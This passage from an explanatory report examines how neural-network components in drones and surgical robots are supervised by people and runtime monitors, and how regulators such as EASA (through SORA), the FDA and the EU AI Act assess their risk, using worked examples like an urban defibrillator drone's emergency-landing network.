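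In an online study, participants chose the right solution more often when the display highlighted the relevant readings and a voice gave the reason. Shortening the spoken message from full sentences to fragments did not make them faster or more accurate. Highlighting each reading only as the voice mentioned it slowed them down. The participants weren't flying real drones, and they knew a problem was coming, so an operator halfway through a quiet shift might do worse.

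Comparable measurements for surgeons are hard to find. In *Comparison of Reaction Response Time between Hand and Foot Controlled Devices*, Pfister, Lue and colleagues (2014) tested how quickly 47 medical professionals could release a switch in simulated microsurgery. Their reaction times give at best a lower limit on how long a takeover would take, because the participants didn't have to work out what had gone wrong.

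### What supervising does to attention

*FleetScape* (2026), which presents an interface for supervising groups of drones, describes changes of control as among the most demanding moments for a supervisor. It identifies two typical problems. Supervisors with little to do become less engaged and may intervene too late. Supervisors can also misjudge what the machine is doing, which researchers call mode error. For example, a surgeon might believe that an arm has stopped when it has only paused to compute its next movements.

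Early warnings can help people take over. Gundappa and colleagues cite one driving experiment in which drivers braked faster if they heard a sound 20 seconds before the takeover request, and another in which an early alert made drivers look at the road more and put aside other tasks sooner. But a monitor can give 20 seconds' notice only of problems that develop slowly, and FoMo-FD's alarm comes about a second after the failure has begun.

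Frequent false alarms can also make a supervisor less attentive. If three in four are false, as in the surgical example above, the supervisor may start to dismiss them. A survey of professional pilots, which Gundappa and colleagues also cite, concluded that designers should minimize unnecessary alerts.

### Whether a human in the loop is enough

People often assume that human supervision makes a fragile network acceptable. In interviews for *Patients' perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, patients expected the surgeon to be present throughout and to intervene if necessary, but also raised the danger of overreliance on the robot. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a 2026 review, says that surgeons remain responsible for emergency takeover.

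A surgeon would probably take over too late to correct a fast error near delicate tissue. If the alarm comes 0.98 s after the error begins and the surgeon needs another 2.72 s, like the average driver, the error goes uncorrected for 3.7 s. An instrument that kept moving at 5 mm/s would travel 18.5 mm in that time, and would cross a 2 mm clearance in the first 0.4 s. The robot should therefore stop by itself at the alarm and leave the recovery to the surgeon. Moving more slowly also helps, because at 1 mm/s the instrument would travel only about 1 mm before the alarm.

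Drones often allow more time for a handover. In the earlier head-on encounter, a pilot would have 13 to 14 s, which is enough for a handover that takes 2.72 s but not for one that takes the full 17 s. A drone flying at 10 m/s would travel 170 m in 17 s. If it can hover safely instead, the operator can use all of that time to understand the problem.

Adding a monitor can also change how well a person supervises. Suppose that, of the same 100 failures in 10,000 tasks, an attentive surgeon without a monitor notices 90 in time and misses ten. A monitor that catches 88 leaves 12 for the surgeon to notice. If the surgeon stays as attentive as before, about one of those 12 is missed. If the surgeon relies on the monitor and notices only half, six are missed. If the surgeon stops watching, all 12 are missed, which is worse than having no monitor. These numbers would be higher if some alarms came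 too late.

When one operator supervises several drones, a drone may have to wait for help. If ten drones each ask for help once every ten minutes and each request takes 17 s to handle, the operator is busy about 28% of the time, and roughly that share of new requests has to wait. Fog could make all ten drones ask at once, and the last would wait more than two and a half minutes. A drone that can't hover safely for that long needs to be able to land automatically.

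People have helped most when they took part continuously. The surgeons in the rabbit operations and the suture-following study guided or helped the robot throughout, so they didn't have to notice a rare failure after watching for a long time. But a robot used this way saves the surgeon less work, and its success rate doesn't show how it would perform if the surgeon only watched.

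## Turning error rates into an approval decision

Regulators decide whether a particular machine, used in a particular way, is safe enough for the people it could hurt, rather than approving a network's error rate. European drone regulators use a method based on a numerical limit on deaths, while manufacturers of surgical robots mostly set their own limits and defend them to the regulator.

### How SORA grades a drone flight

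EU rules divide drone flights into three categories. Light drones that stay at a safe distance from people need no prior authorisation. The heaviest drones, and those that carry passengers, must meet rules like those for crewed aircraft. Many delivery and inspection flights fall between these two, in the "specific" category, where the operator has to assess the risk and obtain an authorisation. Operators usually assess the risk using SORA, the Specific Operations Risk Assessment.

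The current edition, 2.5, is JARUS's *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024). JARUS is an international group of aviation authorities, and its working group also included staff from DJI, Wing, Zipline and Amazon. The UK version took effect on 23 April 2025, according to Mortimer's *Publication of CAP722B Edition 5, UK SORA AMC/GM and RPC AMC/GM* (2025). The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted its own version that September but kept the older edition, 2.0, in force (EASA, 2025).

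SORA's target is fewer than one death on the ground per million flight hours. For mid-air collisions, the target is fewer than one per 10 million flight hours in airspace where pilots mostly keep themselves apart, and fewer than one per billion where air traffic control separates aircraft. JARUS chose these values to match the risk that crewed aviation already poses to bystanders. The ground target covers only deaths, so it excludes injuries like that of the boy who survived the Orlando drone show with serious heart damage. Because it is a rate per hour, it allows more deaths as flying increases. A fleet flying 1,000 hours a day, as estimated earlier for Amazon, could kill someone about every 1,000 days and still be at the limit.

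The operator first finds the ground risk class, which depends on the drone's size, its top speed, and the highest population density under the route or its safety buffer.

| People per km² | Up to 1 m and 25 m/s | Up to 3 m and 35 m/s | Up to 8 m and 75 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled area, no bystanders | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Under 5 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Under 50 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Under 500 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
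| Under 5,000 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| Under 50,000 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| Over 50,000 | 7 | 8 | outside SORA |

Operators can lower the class with mitigations, and each one-class reduction corresponds to roughly a 90% cut in risk. Flying a light drone where most people are indoors lowers the class by one. Avoiding a market square at busy times can lower it by one or two, as can a parachute that makes an impact less deadly. Operators must support larger reductions with stronger evidence.

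The air risk class runs from a, where crewed aircraft rarely fly, to d, where encounters are most likely. Flying at quieter times can lower the class. In every class except a, the operator also needs a detect-and-avoid system or another way of avoiding traffic if nobody is watching the sky around the drone.

The two classes together give a level from I to VI, called the SAIL (Specific Assurance and Integrity Level), which determines how much the operator must prove.

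| Air class | Final ground class 2 or lower | Ground class 3 | Ground class 4 | Ground class 5 | Ground class 6 | Ground class 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | I | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| b | II | II | III | IV | V | VI |
| c | IV | IV | IV | IV | V | VI |
| d | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI | VI |

SORA has 17 safety objectives, such as a trained crew, reliable design and the ability to cope with bad weather. At SAIL I, the operator doesn't have to show compliance with nine of them. At SAIL VI, all 17 apply at the highest of three levels of robustness. Each measure is rated on how much it reduces risk and on how well the operator has proved that it does, and its robustness is the lower of the two ratings. An excellent obstacle detector has low robustness if the only evidence for it is the operator's own statement.

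The evidence requirements get much stricter as the SAIL rises. According to EASA's *Explanatory Note to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025), declarations cover most of the design requirements up to SAIL III. At SAIL IV, the designer needs a verification report from EASA. At SAIL V and VI, the designer needs a type certificate, the kind of design approval that airliners have.

### A ground-risk sum

The reasoning behind the ground risk class fits in one line:

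deaths per hour = losses of control per hour × people per m² × m² struck × chance that a strike kills

Suppose a drone loses control once every 1,000 hours over a suburb with 1,000 people per km², or 10⁻³ per m². If each crash hits an area of 10 m² and kills everyone in it, the expected rate is 10⁻³ × 10⁻³ × 10 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per hour, ten times SORA's limit.

The area struck, called the critical area, is the ground where a falling or sliding drone would be expected to hit a standing person. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) gives 6.5 m² for a 1 m drone and 65 m² for a 3 m one, so 10 m² suits a drone slightly over a metre across. EASA says the JARUS model behind these figures is based on fixed-wing aircraft because they strike a larger area, so the figures may be too high for a multirotor that drops almost straight down.

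Suppose the drone also has a network that chooses an emergency landing site and fails one time in ten. If a successful landing hurts nobody and a failed one is no worse than an ordinary crash, the risk falls to 10⁻⁶ deaths per hour, right at the limit.

Splitting the risk into factors makes it much easier to test. By the rule of three, about 3,000 flight hours without a loss of control would support a rate of at most one loss per 1,000 hours, and 29 successful emergency landings in a row would support a failure rate of at most one in ten. Each limit holds with 95% confidence, so both hold together with at least 90% confidence. Testing the death rate directly would take about three million flight hours without a death.

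The shortcut works only if the landing network's failures are independent of whatever caused the emergency. Suppose one emergency in five comes from a camera fault that also blinds the landing network. The network then fails in all of those emergencies and in a tenth of the others, or 28% overall, and the risk is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶, nearly three times the limit. The engineers would miss this in the 29 test landings if they started every one with a working camera.

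EASA applies a similar principle to parachutes and other devices that soften an impact. To earn credit for one, the designer must make sure that no single failure can both cause the loss of control and weaken the device.

The assumption that a failed landing is no worse than a crash can also be wrong. A network that mistakes smooth tarmac for a good landing site will steer toward the road, whereas a drone that falls at random usually misses it. One earlier landing network often picked flat rooftops, roads or grass.

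### An urban drone with a landing network

That example comes from *Certifying Emergency Landing for Safe Urban UAV* (Guerin, Delmas and Guiochet, 2021), which applied SORA 2.0 to a planned drone to carry defibrillators and similar equipment across a city. The drone was about a metre across, weighed 7 kg and would fly at about 120 m, beyond its operator's sight. If it fell, it would hit the ground at about 48 m/s.

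The drone's ground risk class was 6 and its air risk class was c. Edition 2.0 offered three ways to lower the ground class, and none of them helped enough:

- The operator could keep the route over thinly populated ground, which is impossible in a city full of busy roads.
- A parachute would greatly reduce the danger to a person the drone landed on. But a drone drifting onto a busy road could still cause a crash that killed several people, which the researchers rated as the worst outcome.
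- An emergency response plan could summon help, but a road accident would happen before anyone could act on the plan.

The ground class therefore stayed at 6, which gave SAIL V. Without an adequate response plan, the class rose to 7, which gave SAIL VI. SORA did not forbid the flight, but the researchers judged that the cost of proving such high reliability for the whole system, from aircraft to pilot, could be prohibitive.

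They proposed giving credit for choosing a safe landing site during the emergency. For the lowest level of credit, the chosen sites must contain no busy roads, and no people unless the drone has an effective parachute. The method must also work in the city, season and time of day in which the drone will fly. A higher level would require the software to allow for wind, delays and single failures. By EASA's formula, a drone that flies at 10 m/s, takes a second to open its parachute and then sinks at 5 m/s from 120 m in a 3 m/s wind can travel 82 m sideways. The edge of the site must be at least that far from any road the wind could carry the drone to.

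A declaration would be enough evidence at the lowest level. At the middle level, the authority would check tests on public images and on video from the place of operation, and any function that relies on machine learning would need a runtime monitor. At the highest level, an independent body would validate the system, and the tests would cover a wide range of light and weather.

Guerin and colleagues then built a prototype in which a network labelled roads and vehicles in the camera image, and a monitor checked a proposed site with ten runs of Monte Carlo dropout. The monitor accepted a pixel only if its average road score across the runs plus three standard deviations was at most 0.125, the score from guessing evenly among the network's eight classes. For example, a pixel with an average score of 0.05 passes if the standard deviation is 0.02 but fails if it is 0.03.

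The team reported results for two images. The network did reasonably well on the one from the same collection as its training images, but clearly failed on the other, which was taken at sunset from a different height. The monitor flagged much of the road that the network had missed, but both missed many other stretches. Two images are too few to give a failure rate, and the team presented the results as preliminary. In its larger test a year later, described earlier, the simplest monitor still accepted about 18% of unsafe sites.

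The method was also slow. Checking a 1,024 × 1,024 pixel section took just under five seconds on a workstation graphics processor, about as long as a drone takes to fall freely from 120 m. The method can therefore help only if the drone can still fly, for example after losing its position signal, and a parachute is the only option left if the motors fail.

### What the current edition changes

Edition 2.5 no longer gives credit for an emergency response plan. It adds credit for ground observation, in which the crew or an automatic system watches the ground during the flight and steers away from people. EASA allows cameras on the drone for this if they make it possible to detect bystanders reliably. The UK rule, the CAA's *M1C*, has the same condition and requires the operator to provide evidence.

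This is close to what the 2021 study proposed, but it covers avoiding people throughout the flight rather than choosing where to land. It lowers the risk class by only one. EASA also lets national authorities decide what proof to accept for the technical equipment, so two countries could require very different evidence for the same network.

The defibrillator drone would be easier to approve under the new edition. If its top speed is no more than 25 m/s and the city has between 5,000 and 50,000 people per km², it starts at class 6 again. Most people in a city are indoors, and a 7 kg drone is unlikely to break through a roof, so the operator could lower the class by one for shelter. That gives class 5 and SAIL IV, for which the EU requires a verification report instead of a type certificate.

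Adding credit for a camera with a learned person detector would lower the ground class to 4, but the drone would stay at SAIL IV because its air risk class is still c. If the operator reduced the air risk to class b, the same credit would lower the SAIL from IV to III. Roofs account for the largest reduction in ground class in this case, but they don't protect drivers on a busy road, the people the researchers worried about most.

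### Risk management for surgical robots

Surgical robots have no equivalent of SORA's death limit. Manufacturers generally follow ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices. They list the hazards, estimate the probability and severity of each harm, and compare the result with limits they set in advance, since the standard doesn't specify any.

If a risk is too high, the manufacturer must first try to remove it through the design, then add protective measures, and only then rely on warnings and training. For a robot that might cut the wrong duct, the manufacturer could leave cutting to the surgeon, add a monitor that stops the arm, or warn the surgeon to check the duct before each cut. The manufacturer then checks whether these measures create new risks, weighs the remaining risk against the benefit to patients, and keeps collecting information after the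 device goes on sale.

Engineers often split the probability of harm into the chance that a hazardous situation arises and the chance that it then injures the patient. Suppose a network mistakes the common bile duct for the cystic duct in one operation in 1,000, and the surgeon catches nine in ten of those mistakes before the cut. The robot would then cut the wrong duct in one operation in 10,000. If the surgeon starts paying less attention and catches only half, the rate rises to one in 2,000. The manufacturer can measure the first probability on recorded operations, but the second depends on how surgeons behave after months of using a robot that rarely fails.

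A proposed limit also needs a comparison with surgeons working without the robot. One wrong cut in 10,000 operations might be an improvement if those surgeons make the same mistake more often on similar patients. A robot tested only on straightforward cases could look safer than surgeons who also treat inflamed and scarred gallbladders.

### Comparison with an earlier device

In the United States, most moderate-risk devices reach the market through a 510(k) submission, in which the manufacturer compares the new device with one already legally on sale. The FDA clears the new device if it has the same intended use as the existing one and is as safe and effective. It can use different technology if that doesn't raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can use a route called De Novo. High-risk devices need premarket approval, which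 usually requires clinical trials.

The comparison works well for a robot with a slightly better camera. It is harder to apply to a robot that decides by itself where to cut, because the surgeon made that decision on the earlier robot. The FDA would have good reason to treat this as a different question of safety. A learned feature that only highlights anatomy on the screen fits more easily. In the recall study described earlier, AI devices without reported clinical validation had higher odds of a recall, which is some reason to be cautious about thin evidence.

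Learned components also change after approval. Since a 2022 change in US law, manufacturers can ask the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses their risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission, as long as it follows the plan.

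For a network that outlines instruments, a plan might allow retraining on smoky video if the Dice score in smoke rises and the scores for blood and low light don't fall. Without the second condition, the plan would also allow retraining that made the network worse in blood or low light. Using the network for a different operation would normally need a new submission, because it changes the intended use.

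Small approved changes could in theory add up to a very different device. US law limits this by requiring later manufacturers to compare their products with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one altered under the plan. A plan also creates a record of what changed and when, which would help investigators with cases like TruDi, where the manufacturer added machine learning to a device already on sale.

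### Rules written for machine learning

Aviation software standards traditionally require developers to trace each piece of code to a written requirement. Developers can't do this for a neural network, because no written requirement determines whether a particular weight should be 0.31 or 0.29. EASA's non-binding 2024 guidance on machine learning describes an alternative called "learning assurance", in which developers define the conditions the network will operate in, show that the training and test data cover them, and provide evidence that the network performs well on new data from those conditions. The guidance covers systems that assist people or work with them, not fully autonomous ones. The FAA's 2024 roadmap, also non-binding, distinguishes networks that stay fixed after training from those that keep learning in use, which are much harder to approve because they soon differ from the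 version that was tested.

US rules for small drones require the operator to keep the aircraft in sight unless the FAA grants a waiver. In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond the operator's sight. Under the proposal, manufacturers would declare that their drones meet standards accepted by the FAA, and operators would need a permit or a certificate depending on the scale and risk of their flights. The tests in those standards would mainly determine how strictly the rule controls a learned obstacle detector.

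The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an independent body must assess the device before it is sold. This would include a surgical robot with a learned policy. The manufacturer must manage risks, use suitable training data, keep logs, make human oversight possible, and achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The act sets no minimum accuracy for a network that identifies ducts, so the manufacturer and the assessor have to agree on one. The act leaves most requirements for aircraft to aviation law.

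### Whether existing rules are enough

JARUS designed SORA for every level of automation. SORA sets objectives instead of prescribing technology, so either a network or a human observer can earn credit for achieving the same result. Regulators can also limit the harm from a network they don't fully understand by keeping the drone away from people. This is a strong argument for allowing drones over farmland, but it doesn't apply to a surgical robot, which has to work inside the patient.

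Operators and manufacturers have reason to resist additional requirements. EASA says that after nearly four years of using the older SORA, operators and national authorities asked for clearer and simpler procedures. The defibrillator case also supports the complaint that rules can be too strict, because the drone could get no credit for a safety feature that might have saved lives, and patients would have had to wait longer for a defibrillator.

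Guerin and colleagues nevertheless want stricter evidence for the feature itself. They argue that checks during design can't be enough for a vision network, because nobody can write a rigorous specification of what it should do with every image, so a monitor should also check it in flight. None of SORA's 17 objectives mentions machine learning. An inspector could examine a network under the objectives on reliable design or bad weather, but these don't specify how many winter images to require or how many missed people to accept.

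Security is another gap. EASA removed JARUS's detailed cybersecurity requirements from the European version because it judged them disproportionate to the risk. It still stresses the need for a vulnerability assessment, particularly above SAIL III. Even a thorough assessment of hacking risks might miss the printed-umbrella attack described earlier, because that attack needs no access to the drone's software.

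The existing rules are clearer about how much risk to allow than about how to measure a neural network's contribution to it. SORA's limit of one death per million hours can apply to a drone whether or not it uses a neural network. But an authority that accepts a one-in-ten failure rate for a landing network also has to decide which cities, weather and camera faults the test landings must include, because a network that passes in summer may fail over snow.
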